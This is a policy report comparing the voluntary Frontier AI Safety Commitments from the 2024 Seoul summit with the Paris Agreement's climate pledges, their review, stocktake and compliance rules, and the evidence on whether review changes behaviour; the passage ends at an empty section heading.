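# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments compared with national pledges under the Paris Agreement

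## Two systems in which participants write their own pledges

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises by AI companies to set their own limits on severe risk and to publish how they will stay within those limits. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced the commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. "Frontier AI" means general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced existing models.

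The Paris Agreement is a legally binding treaty on climate change. *The Paris Agreement*, a guide from the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), reports that 195 parties adopted the treaty on 12 December 2015 and that 194 belonged to it in January 2026. The treaty's goal is to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country decides how much it will contribute.

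Under both the Paris Agreement and the Seoul Commitments, participants write their own pledges. Brazil chose its own emissions cuts, and Google decided for itself which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release. The two systems differ mostly in when a pledge comes up for renewal, what the participant must report, and who reads the reports.

### Who pays and who benefits

Climate change and catastrophic AI risk both invite free riding, because whoever takes precautions bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose a hundred equal countries can each make an emissions cut that costs the country 10 and is worth 100 to the world. Each cut benefits every country by 1, so a country that cuts alone loses 9. If all of them cut, each pays 10 and receives 100. But whatever the others do, each country is better off by 9 if it doesn't cut.

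Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, used it as a simplified picture of climate politics. They noted that for all but a few very large emitters, a country's own future emissions add almost nothing to the damage it will suffer. Timing makes the problem worse because, as Falkner (2016) pointed out in *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics*, the spending comes now and the benefit arrives decades later, well outside the electoral cycle of the government that would have to defend it.

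Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, made a similar argument about AI companies. A careful developer pays for testing and for research into misuse, and sometimes gives up a profitable product. It also loses time, which hurts it if being first to market matters. Part of the harm it prevents would have fallen on people who aren't its customers, much as a car with bad brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. And since customers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is, they will not pay extra for a safer one. The company gets only part of the benefit of its caution, so it invests too little in safety. Safety research has the same problem because anyone can use the results. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 proposal for new international bodies, treats AI safety as a public good that may be underfunded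 by default.

The argument depends on a first-mover advantage, which Askell and her co-authors conceded may be weak or absent, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and often do better. They were analyzing pessimistic scenarios, not making a forecast. They saw room for cooperation because they believed that many companies would prefer to be more careful than competition allows.

In the textbook case of pollution, the damage falls on a third party, but in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of the race to build human-level AI, the disaster harms the racers as well. That should encourage some care, but a company that weighs the whole prize against only its own share of a worldwide loss will still take more risk than the world would choose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, described AI as a mixture of older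 problems: a chance of human extinction, as with nuclear and biological weapons, and short-term economic gains that restrictions would sacrifice, as with environmental rules.

The two systems also differ in the number of players. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists faster development, more diverse actors and more immediate competition as reasons why climate institutions may not transfer to AI. Perlo's *After Paris* (2025) instead stresses that few countries, chiefly the United States and China, control the most advanced AI, whereas emissions come from everywhere. Both can be right, because the first paper refers to kinds of actor and the second to states. Members of a small group should find it easier to monitor one another, but each also has more to gain by pulling ahead.

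### From negotiated targets to pledge and review

One remedy for free riding is to negotiate each state's obligations and punish those that fall short. This works fairly well in trade, because a state that breaks World Trade Organization rules can lose benefits it values. But Keohane and Oppenheimer observed that nobody can withhold a stable climate from a state that cheats, and trade sanctions also hurt businesses in the country that imposes them. Threats of sanctions were believable under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals because cheap substitutes appeared quickly and few states held out, but replacing fossil fuels costs far more.

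The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set negotiated targets for greenhouse gas emissions. According to the UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol*, these targets were binding on 37 industrialised and formerly communist countries and the European Union, averaged a 5 per cent cut from 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012, and were backed by a compliance system. The United States never ratified the protocol, Canada missed its target and withdrew, and developing countries, including China, had no targets.

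Falkner argued that binding targets had turned the climate talks into a fight over how to share the burden. At the 2009 Copenhagen conference, the leaders of the United States, China, India and other countries avoided that fight by settling for voluntary pledges, an approach that the 2015 Paris Agreement adopted and developed. Under this approach, called pledge and review, participants choose their own promises and others then examine them. It relies on comparison and embarrassment instead of penalties, since a government that promises little, or promises much and does little, has to do so in public.

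Keohane and Oppenheimer thought that reaching agreement had required major compromises. Obligations were vague, and governments kept wide discretion, which many would be tempted to use to do less. They believed the treaty could work only through domestic politics, if groups that wanted climate action could cite their own government's pledge against it. On that account, reviewing pledges matters at least as much as making them, because outsiders can make little use of a promise they cannot check.

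### What a country pledges

A nationally determined contribution, or NDC, is the climate pledge that each party to the Paris Agreement writes for itself and renews every five years. *Q&A*, an explainer from the American climate think tank C2ES, gives the example of the first United States NDC, in which the country pledged to cut greenhouse gas emissions across its whole economy to between 26 and 28 per cent below the 2005 level by 2025. The United States chose the percentage, the base year and the deadline itself.

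Countries wrote their first pledges in 2015 and a second round in 2020 and 2021. A third round, covering action through 2035, was due in 2025, according to the United Nations' *What are the NDCs?*. The treaty requires every party to have an NDC and to pursue domestic measures to achieve it, but does not set how large the pledge must be.

### What a company pledges

Britain and South Korea jointly hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government's opening-day press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists sixteen signatories to the Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more had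 joined by 7 February 2025, when MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the addition of Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. States did not sign the Commitments. On the summit's second day, 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate statement in which they agreed to work on shared risk thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*.

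Each company pledged to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess and limit severe risks from its models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which made the frameworks due by the next summit, the AI Action Summit, held in the city of Paris in February 2025. In this report, "Paris" alone always means the climate treaty.

These documents include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic (2023) announced the first of them on 19 September 2023, before the Seoul summit, with a ladder of safety levels loosely modelled on the American biosafety standards for handling dangerous organisms. METR, the research non-profit that introduced the idea of such policies, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and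 found that most describe dangerous capabilities to watch for, protection against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse by customers, and conditions for halting work.

Most frameworks centre on a threshold, a level of capability or risk that the company says it will not pass without adequate safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) illustrates this with an example. If a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that customers cannot easily get that help from it. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers from training that make up the model, because a thief who has them can remove its refusals. A developer that can do neither should not release the model, or even store it, until it can.

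It is hard to determine whether the "if" condition has been met. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they produced a weapon. Testers therefore set easier tasks, such as questions in biology and chemistry. A model that fails them is probably well short of the threshold, but one that passes may or may not have reached it, so a prudent company leaves a margin and adds safeguards early.

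A safety framework is therefore a different kind of promise from the American NDC. The NDC sets a target of emissions 26 per cent below 2005 levels by a fixed date, and anyone with the emissions inventory can check whether it was met. An if-then promise may, for years, require little beyond testing. Carnegie considers this an advantage because people who think the danger is remote can accept the same wording as people who think it is close. The main burden comes when a model nears the threshold, and it may be large, with rivals perhaps a few months behind.

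| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2015 | Countries adopt the Paris Agreement |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic announces the first company safety framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree to the Seoul commitments |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit, the deadline for the frameworks |

### Ratchet, stocktake and transparency rules

Letting participants write their own pledges is easy, but keeping those pledges from staying weak is harder. The Paris Agreement has three mechanisms to prevent this, and this report also uses them to assess the Seoul commitments.

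A **ratchet** is a rule or practice by which each new pledge must be at least as strong as the last. A country that has promised a 26 per cent cut may next promise 30, but not 20. The treaty's wording is slightly stricter, since each NDC is to go beyond the one before. A company's new version of its framework would go against the ratchet if it relaxed a threshold or dropped a safeguard. Frameworks are harder to compare than percentages because a new version may tighten one passage and loosen another.

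A **stocktake** is a scheduled collective assessment of whether all the pledges together are enough to reach a common goal. This is separate from checking whether each participant has kept its pledge, since every country could meet its NDC and the world could still overshoot 2°C. The UNFCCC's *Key aspects of the Paris Agreement* gives the schedule as 2023 and every five years after that. A stocktake needs a goal to measure against. For climate change that goal is the temperature limit, but it is much less clear what the goal would be for AI.

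**Transparency rules** set the same requirements for every participant on what to report, in what form, how often, and who checks it. Without such rules, one company may publish two hundred pages about a new model while its rival publishes two, and readers have no good way to compare them. Parties to the Paris Agreement report under a shared system, and outside technical experts review what they submit.

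Under the treaty, the three devices form a loop. National reports supply the evidence for the stocktake, and its findings inform the next round of NDCs. The UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions (NDCs)* describes these as going into a public registry, where anyone can compare them with the previous round. The treaty's compliance mechanism is explicitly non-punitive, so a government that would rather do nothing faces pressure only from this loop and from how its own voters and neighbours judge the results.

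## How the Paris Agreement sets, reports and reviews pledges

The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* sets out the main duties in this loop in 29 articles, and a rulebook that the parties adopted in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018 adds the detail. The legal force of a provision depends largely on its verb. "Shall" creates a legal duty, "should" makes a recommendation and "may" gives permission. One of the most important sentences in the treaty uses "will", and lawyers disagree about how much force it has.

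### Filing a pledge

Article 4.9 sets the five-year interval between NDCs. Article 4.2 contains the duties to file an NDC and to pursue domestic measures towards it.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, distinguished between these duties in an advisory opinion of July 2025. Filing an NDC is an obligation of result, so a country that does not file one has broken the treaty, however hard it tried. Pursuing domestic measures is an obligation of conduct, so a government must make its best efforts and choose measures that could reasonably reach the target, but it does not have to guarantee that they succeed.

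A country that promises to cut emissions by 40 per cent and passes laws that its analysts expect to achieve this has kept to the treaty, even if it manages only 35 per cent because a long drought shuts down its hydroelectric dams. A country has probably broken the treaty if it makes the same promise, passes no laws, and reaches 40 per cent only because its steel industry collapses.

The treaty is much less specific about what an NDC should contain. Under Article 4.3, each new one "will represent a progression" beyond the current one and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", in the light of its responsibilities, capabilities and national circumstances. Neither test has a formula. A country that raises its target from 30 to 31 per cent has progressed, and nobody has defined any given country's highest possible ambition. Developed countries should lead with absolute, economy-wide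 targets, and developing countries may move towards them over time.

Countries have more detailed instructions on how to describe their pledges. The part of the rulebook on NDCs, the UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21*, applies in full from a country's second NDC onwards. It calls for a base year, a numerical target, an end date, the sectors and gases covered, and the methods of calculation. Countries should also try to keep counting any source of emissions they have once included, which makes it harder to meet a target by dropping a sector such as farming from the total.

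Each government must also explain why it considers its NDC fair and ambitious. The Oxford law professor Lavanya Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations* (2026), observed that this lets countries choose whichever justification suits them. A populous country can point to its low emissions per person, and a small one to its tiny share of global emissions. The other items apply only "as applicable" to the type of pledge, so a country that promises policies instead of a percentage has less to disclose.

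Governments have tried for more than ten years to agree on features that every NDC should share. At Katowice they postponed the question until 2024, and in 2024 they postponed it again until 2026.

### Reporting and expert review

Article 13 requires parties to report regularly on their emissions and on progress towards their NDCs. Under the rulebook, they do this in a biennial transparency report. The first reports were due from both developed and developing countries by 31 December 2024, according to *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Report* (2025) by PATPA, a partnership that supports countries with their climate reporting.

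Governments mostly calculate their emissions instead of measuring them. They multiply figures such as tonnes of coal burned or numbers of cattle by an estimate of the emissions from each, so the total depends on the method. The reporting rules that the UNFCCC published after Katowice therefore require every party to use guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Parties must also use the same factors to convert methane and other gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

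The rules allow a country to leave out a source of emissions as insignificant only if it probably emits less than 0.05 per cent of the national total or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower. Together, the omitted sources must stay below 0.1 per cent of the national total.

Developing countries that lack the staff or data may use looser versions of some rules. Their limit for leaving out a single source, for instance, is 0.1 per cent or one million tonnes. Each country decides whether it needs this flexibility, but must explain what it cannot do and estimate when it will improve. Reviewers may not question the decision. The least developed countries and small island states report at their own discretion.

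A team of outside experts then checks whether the report follows the reporting rules, considers the country's progress in carrying out its NDC, and identifies areas for improvement. As Rajamani pointed out, the rulebook expressly bars reviewers from making political judgments or assessing whether an NDC is adequate. The country must also discuss its progress with other governments, but this discussion too covers how it is carrying out its pledge, not whether it should have promised more.

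The reporting rules are due for review by 2028. C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) examined how governments could update them without reopening disputes over sensitive subjects such as finance.

### The United Kingdom's first review

The United Kingdom began under a joint European Union pledge to cut emissions to at least 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030. After leaving the EU, it filed its own NDC in December 2020, with a target of at least 68 per cent by 2030. It filed a revised version with the same target in September 2022. In January 2025 it filed a new NDC, with a target of at least 81 per cent by 2035.

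The UK government submitted its *United Kingdom’s first Biennial Transparency Report* (2024) to the UNFCCC on 24 December 2024, a week before the deadline. Nine experts, including some from China, Brazil, Germany and Côte d'Ivoire, reviewed it in London from 19 to 23 May 2025. They sent the government a draft of their review for comment, and the UNFCCC published the final version, *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* (2025), on 17 October.

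The table below uses the review's figures. Emissions are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, after subtracting what forests and other land absorb.

| | Net emissions | Cut from base year |
|---|---|---|
| Base year (1990 for most gases) | 817.1 | – |
| 2022 | 407.8 | 50.1% |
| 2030, projected with existing policies | 335.2 | 59.0% |
| 2030, projected with additional policies | 328.5 | 59.8% |
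| 2030 target | 261.5 | 68.0% |

By 2022 the UK had made nearly three-quarters of the promised cut. It had eight years to cut the remaining 146 million tonnes, or about 18 million tonnes a year, compared with an average of about 13 million a year since 1990.

The government's own projections put it 67 to 74 million tonnes short of the target. They may have been too pessimistic, since the main projection counted only policies adopted by June 2024, and the government had not yet estimated the effect of its plan for clean electricity by 2030. Still, the gap is large enough that an outsider would want to know how the government planned to close it.

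The UNFCCC reviewers included the projections in their report but did not use them to assess progress. The rulebook prohibits using projections this way unless the country has chosen one as its baseline. The reviewers noted how far emissions still had to fall and concluded that it was too early in the 2021–2030 period to assess progress properly.

The reviewers recommended improvements to the UK's reporting on 28 points. Eighteen concerned the emissions inventory, where the reviewers found gaps in the figures for agriculture and waste. The tables on financial and other support for developing countries had also arrived about two months late. The reviewers did not recommend that the UK cut emissions faster.

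The review came too late to affect the 2035 target, which the government had filed almost four months before the experts arrived. That target is clearly a progression from 68 per cent. On the current base-year figure, it would cut emissions to about 155 million tonnes. The reviewers' remit does not include judging whether the UK could have promised more.

The UK government must report every two years, and its next report is due in 2026. The final check on the 2030 target will come in 2032, when the UK submits its inventory for 2030 and recalculates both the base-year figure and the target. By then the UK will be well into carrying out its 2035 pledge, and the deadline for submitting a pledge for the years after 2035 will have passed.

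### The first global stocktake

The first stocktake under Article 14 had three stages. From late 2021, the secretariat gathered national reports, scientific findings and submissions from governments and other groups. Experts and government delegates discussed this material in three rounds of meetings between June 2022 and June 2023, and the two people who chaired the meetings published a summary in September 2023. At the December 2023 climate conference in Dubai, governments negotiated a joint text on how to respond to the findings.

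In that text, which the International Court of Justice later quoted, the parties acknowledged that they were "not yet collectively on track" to meet the treaty's goals. To hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions from 2019 levels by 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035. The parties called on one another to help triple the world's renewable energy capacity and move away from fossil fuels in energy systems. They also encouraged governments to include targets covering every sector and greenhouse gas in their next NDCs, due in 2025.

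Each government had to explain in its new NDC how the stocktake had informed it. The Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, described this requirement in a guide for countries preparing their pledges. Rajamani cited a UNFCCC review of 64 NDCs from 2024 and 2025, in which 88 per cent of the parties reported that the stocktake had informed their pledge and 80 per cent explained how. These figures are weak evidence that the stocktake changed any target, because they come from the governments' own accounts and a government can credit the stocktake for a target it had already chosen.

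Under the rulebook, the stocktake may not focus on individual parties or prescribe policies, so nobody divides the 60 per cent cut among countries. A government can accept that the world needs a cut of that size and still offer 30 per cent, arguing that richer countries or larger emitters should do more. Every other government can make a similar case. The stocktake therefore does little to solve the free-rider problem, although it gives voters and campaigners an agreed figure for the total.

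Biennial transparency reports are supposed to supply evidence for the stocktake, but the first reports were due a year after the first stocktake ended in 2023. That stocktake had to rely on reports from an older system with different rules for developed and developing countries. The next stocktake, due in 2028, should have more comparable evidence.

### Compliance and withdrawal

Article 15 creates the compliance mechanism, which is a committee of experts. The committee can hold a dialogue with a country, help it find money or training, recommend an action plan, or publish a finding that the country has missed a requirement. It cannot fine a country or suspend its rights.

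The committee can open a case on its own initiative only for certain procedural failures, such as not filing an NDC or a biennial report. Rajamani found that it had used this power readily, opening cases on 171 parties over NDCs by April 2025. But the rulebook bars it from addressing the content of what a country files, so it cannot open a case over a weak pledge filed on time.

Under Article 28, a country can also leave the Paris Agreement by giving notice once it has been a party for three years, and its membership ends a year later. The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, so its first members could not leave this way until 4 November 2020. The United States left on that day, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. A country that leaves the 1992 UN climate convention automatically leaves the Paris Agreement too. The right to leave limits how hard other countries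 can press a reluctant government, since it can respond by giving a year's notice.

### Whether a country may lower its pledge

In 2017 a new American administration was unhappy with the NDC it had inherited, and lawyers argued about whether a country could remain in the treaty and promise less. Article 4.11 lets a party adjust its NDC at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". C2ES (2017) interpreted the article as encouraging greater ambition without legally requiring it, and as not prohibiting a weaker NDC.

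The opposing argument is that expressly permitting countries to raise their pledges would have had little point if they were already free to raise or lower them. It also seems odd to expect every NDC to improve on the last while allowing a government to weaken one immediately after filing it. But Article 4.3 compares a new NDC with the previous one, whereas Article 4.11 concerns changes to an existing NDC. A country might therefore comply with one article while doing something the other may not allow.

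The United States and Kuwait argued before the International Court of Justice that nobody could review the content of an NDC, according to Just Security, a law and policy publication. The Court rejected that position in a unanimous opinion in 2025.

The International Court of Justice concluded that a country's discretion over its NDC "is limited". Each NDC must be more demanding than the last and capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal. All countries' NDCs together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Each government must do its utmost to ensure that its NDC reflects its highest possible ambition, which depends on the country's past emissions, level of development and circumstances. Mayer (2024) had already considered treating the phrase "highest possible ambition" as a legal test in *The ‘Highest Possible Ambition’ on Climate Change Mitigation as a Legal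 Standard*.

The Court relied partly on the treaty's purpose and its reporting rules. It reasoned that duties to explain and account for an NDC would be meaningless if governments could put anything they liked in it. It also read "will" in Article 4.3 as prescriptive, even though the treaty uses "shall" elsewhere.

On this reading, a country that follows one NDC with a weaker one breaks the treaty. Lowering an NDC halfway through its term is harder to judge, because the Court based its reasoning on Article 4.3, not Article 4.11. A government could reduce its pledge from 50 to 40 per cent, then file a new one for 45 per cent and present it as progress. It would still have to show that 40 per cent was its highest possible ambition soon after promising 50. That might be possible after a war or an economic collapse, but a change of government would be a much weaker justification.

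Rajamani found the Court's reading of "will" unconvincing. Eleven of the nineteen paragraphs in Article 4 use "shall", and elsewhere in the article "will" is used only for predictions, such as that emissions will take longer to peak in developing countries. She concluded that Article 4.3 expresses a strong expectation but does not impose a duty. Rajamani had acted as counsel for Vanuatu, which led the countries seeking a strong opinion, so she had no obvious reason to play down the result.

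She also questioned the Court's decision to treat 1.5°C as the main temperature goal. The treaty puts "well below 2°C" first, and the later decisions the Court relied on repeat both figures. She was more persuaded by the Court's conclusion that the treaty sets some requirements for what NDCs contain.

An advisory opinion does not bind governments. No body within the treaty can apply this one, even to governments that accept it, because the expert reviewers, the compliance committee and the stocktake all lack the power to judge a single country's target. Rajamani argued that the opinion had widened the gap between what the treaty requires and what its institutions can check. Governments did not mention the opinion in their decisions at the November 2025 climate conference in Belém, Brazil.

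National courts have more power to act on the opinion. In January 2026 the Hague District Court cited it in a case that Greenpeace and eight residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, had brought against the Netherlands. The court ruled that the Dutch government was acting unlawfully because its climate policy did not contribute a fair share to the worldwide effort to limit warming to 1.5°C.

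## What the Paris pledges have achieved, and whether review changes behaviour

The Paris rules are a good standard for judging the Seoul commitments only if they change what governments do. Governments have now completed one full cycle, from pledges to a stocktake to new pledges, so there is a record to examine. Researchers have also used laboratory games, surveys and economic models to test whether review changes behaviour.

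### Late pledges and late reports

New NDCs, most of them with targets for 2035, were due on 10 February 2025. Journalists who checked the public registry that day found that 13 of the treaty's 195 parties had filed. By the end of September, 64 had. These pledges covered about 30 per cent of global emissions, too small a share to draw conclusions about the whole world, according to UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025). In November, 53 parties filed around the climate conference in Belém, according to UNDP, the UN's development agency. At the end of the year, India and Argentina were the only members of the G20 group of large economies that had not filed.

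| Date | Parties with a new NDC |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (deadline) | 13 |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 |
| 10 July 2026 | 149 |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 |

The July figure comes from the *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) of PAICC, the treaty's compliance committee. The November figure comes from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that governments discussed at their latest conference but did not adopt. Twenty-one months after the deadline, 27 of the 194 remaining parties had not filed.

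The committee opened 208 cases in 2025, 171 of them about NDCs, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). It sent letters and reminders and offered consultations. C2ES's *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the “Era of Implementation”* (2026) credits this work with contributing to 106 of the pledges that followed. The letters may well have helped, since a short-staffed environment ministry can use a reminder from the UN to get attention from the rest of its government. But the committee wrote to the late parties as a group, so there are no similar countries that went without a letter to compare them with. The jump in pledges in November 2025 also looks more like the effect of a conference where governments did not want to arrive without one.

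By July 2026, twelve countries had not answered any of the committee's messages. Publicity is the committee's strongest tool, but its members could not agree whether to name the twelve countries publicly. They put off the decision and invited the countries to a consultation in September.

The other 37 cases seem mostly to concern the first biennial transparency reports, due at the end of 2024. If so, about 70 per cent of the 119 countries with a firm duty to report had done so when the committee acted. By July 2026, 105 of them had reported. Including those from the least developed countries and small island states, 140 first reports had arrived by November.

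Reviewing the first reports has been slower. Experts had completed 112 reviews by November 2026, and about 80 countries had taken part in the discussion with other governments that follows each review. The committee calculated in July that 108 parties would still be waiting for that discussion after the November session. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, so most countries will have to write a second report before other governments have discussed their first.

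### What the pledges would do to emissions

If governments carry out the 154 NDCs filed between January 2024 and August 2026, global emissions in 2035 will be 6 per cent below their 2019 level. The cut will be 9 per cent if they also meet their conditional targets, which depend on things such as foreign funding. Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) takes both figures from the latest UN synthesis and compares them with the cut of about 60 per cent needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. A year earlier the UN had estimated a 10 per cent cut, but it had to model many missing pledges and still counted the United States.

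The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which makes its own comparison each year, estimated in October 2026 that the pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported. This differs from the UN synthesis partly because UNEP measures from 2025, when emissions were higher than in 2019. UNEP also concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C by a clear margin. The best path still open peaks at 1.7 or 1.8°C before falling, and it requires a 45 per cent cut by 2035. The present pledges also fall short of the 24 per cent cut required for the weaker goal of staying below 2°C, according to UNEP's summary as reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

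UNEP also estimates how much warming emissions would cause by the end of the century. The 2026 figures below come from Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

| UNEP edition | With existing policies | If governments keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Projected warming under the pledges fell by 0.3°C in 2025, but a third of that drop came from a change in UNEP's method, as Inside Climate News noted. According to the abstract of UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C, so the new NDCs had "barely moved the needle". The projection rose again in 2026.

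Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, reaches nearly the same conclusion. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects warming of 2.7°C under existing policies and 2.6°C under the targets for 2030 and 2035, and describes progress as having essentially stalled for five years. In December 2015, the project estimated 3.6°C under the policies of the time and 2.7°C under the first pledges. By these estimates, existing policies now match what governments promised in 2015, but near-term promises have hardly improved. Long-term targets, many of them for net-zero emissions around the middle of the century, would lower the figure to 2.1°C, but later governments would have to do most of that work.

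UNEP's 2015 estimate for the first pledges was higher, at 3 to 3.5°C, because it reported the warming that the world would have a two-in-three chance of staying below, not a middle estimate. The pledges appear to have improved greatly if UNEP's figure is the starting point, but hardly at all if Climate Action Tracker's is.

### The ratchet and the American exit

The International Energy Agency (IEA) tested the ratchet more directly by calculating how fast each round of pledges would change carbon dioxide emissions from energy, which had grown by about 1.1 per cent a year since 2010. The first pledges implied growth of 0.6 per cent a year. The revised pledges, which governments filed around the 2021 Glasgow conference, implied a fall of about 1 per cent a year until 2030. According to the IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*, the latest round implies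 growth of 0.4 per cent a year until 2035, or a fall of 0.3 per cent a year if countries also meet their conditional targets.

So the total went backwards between the second round and the third. Because the IEA had removed the United States from the latest total, the sum could get worse even if every remaining country promised more than before. The decline therefore does not show that any country broke the rule on progression, which applies to each party separately.

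The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, abandoning the pledges it had made in April 2021 and December 2024, and was still outside the treaty late in the year. Its administration had also announced that it would quit the 1992 climate convention, which would make a return harder because only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement. No other country had followed the United States out by July 2026, although any country worried about competing with American industry had a reason to.

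### Whether the treaty caused the improvement

Stiell (2026), who heads the UN climate secretariat, wrote in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* that the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming without climate cooperation through the UN. He put warming at about 2.6°C if governments carry out all their current pledges.

Comparing 4°C with 2.6°C favours the Paris Agreement in two ways. The 2.6°C figure assumes that every government meets its pledges. The 4°C figure comes from the upper part of the range of forecasts made before 2015, and the draft text at the November 2026 conference more cautiously attributed it to "some projections". Climate Action Tracker's figure for the policies of 2015 was 3.6°C.

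A larger problem is that an old forecast does not show what would have happened without the treaty. In November, IISD (2025), a sustainable development think tank, relayed a UN estimate that emissions would rise by 20 to 48 per cent between 2019 and 2035 without the new commitments. The trade website Greentech Lead describes the same range as a projection from before the Paris Agreement. If so, using it as the baseline attributes to the treaty everything that forecasters at the time failed to foresee.

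According to UNEP's 2026 summary, solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. German subsidies and Chinese factories were already driving down the price of solar panels before any government had written a Paris pledge. The treaty may have caused some of the later growth by persuading investors that demand would last, but cheap panels would have sold without it.

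Global emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that. The treaty could have caused this slowdown, but so could clean technology becoming cheap at about the same time. Over the past decade, emissions fell by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes in 63 countries and rose by 7.2 billion in 124. Nearly all of these countries belonged to the treaty, so membership cannot explain why emissions fell in some and rose in others.

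Pledges can also follow from falling emissions instead of causing them. A government that expects its coal plants to close for commercial reasons can pledge the resulting cut without changing its plans. Climate Action Tracker's rule for such cases is to ignore any target that allows more emissions than the country's policies are already expected to produce.

In Britain, the effect of the Paris Agreement is hard to separate from that of domestic law. Britain's system of legally binding carbon budgets dates from 2008, seven years before Paris, and would presumably have gone on producing targets anyway. But the government asked its climate advisers for a 2035 target because an NDC was due, and it adopted the 81 per cent cut they recommended. The treaty probably affected when Britain announced the target and how it described it, but it is much less certain whether the treaty affected the size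 of the cut.

Researchers cannot properly measure the treaty's effect because almost every country joined at about the same time, leaving no group of similar countries outside it for comparison. They have instead studied parts of the process in settings where they can make comparisons.

### Review in a laboratory game

In *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) ran a game in which small groups of players could avoid a shared loss only by paying enough into a common fund. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player did best by letting the others pay. The players chose a group target, announced how much each would contribute, and then decided how much to pay. Only some groups went through a review of what their members had promised and done.

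Review led the groups to set higher targets and pledge more, but it had little effect on how much they paid.

This experiment provides the cleanest evidence available on whether review changes behaviour, because the groups differed only in whether they had a review. It also matters for interpreting the climate record, since review might raise pledges without changing behaviour. But the sessions were short, and the players were strangers spending their own winnings, with no voters, courts or newspapers to answer to. Keohane and Oppenheimer expected review to work by giving a government's critics at home something to quote. If they were right, the experiment left out the main way review works.

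### Shame and public opinion

Tingley and Tomz (2022) studied that missing part in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*. They gave national samples of Americans different descriptions of how a country had performed under the Paris Agreement and how other countries had reacted. They assigned the descriptions at random, so a difference in answers between the groups could be attributed to the criticism.

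Foreign criticism increased support for keeping the promise. The effect was strongest against countries that had partly kept their pledges, and weaker against those that had done nothing or had kept them in full. Countries that had partly kept their pledges could reduce its effect by defending themselves, for example with an excuse or a counter-accusation. Criticism from allies worked no better than criticism from other countries, and Democrats responded to it more than Republicans did.

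The partisan difference matters because Republican administrations made both decisions to leave the Paris Agreement. In the experiments, shaming changed American opinion, but it had the least effect on the voters those administrations depended on. The experiments also measured what people told a pollster just after reading a short text, not whether it changed how they voted.

An earlier study by the same two researchers, *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), asked people in the United States and 25 other countries how they wanted to treat countries that polluted too much. Few wanted their own country to match the polluter by cutting emissions less. Many were willing to shame it publicly or impose economic sanctions, particularly if it was violating a treaty. This suggests that a formal promise, even an unenforceable one, gives critics a stronger basis for pressure than a general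 expectation of good behaviour.

### What the experts expect

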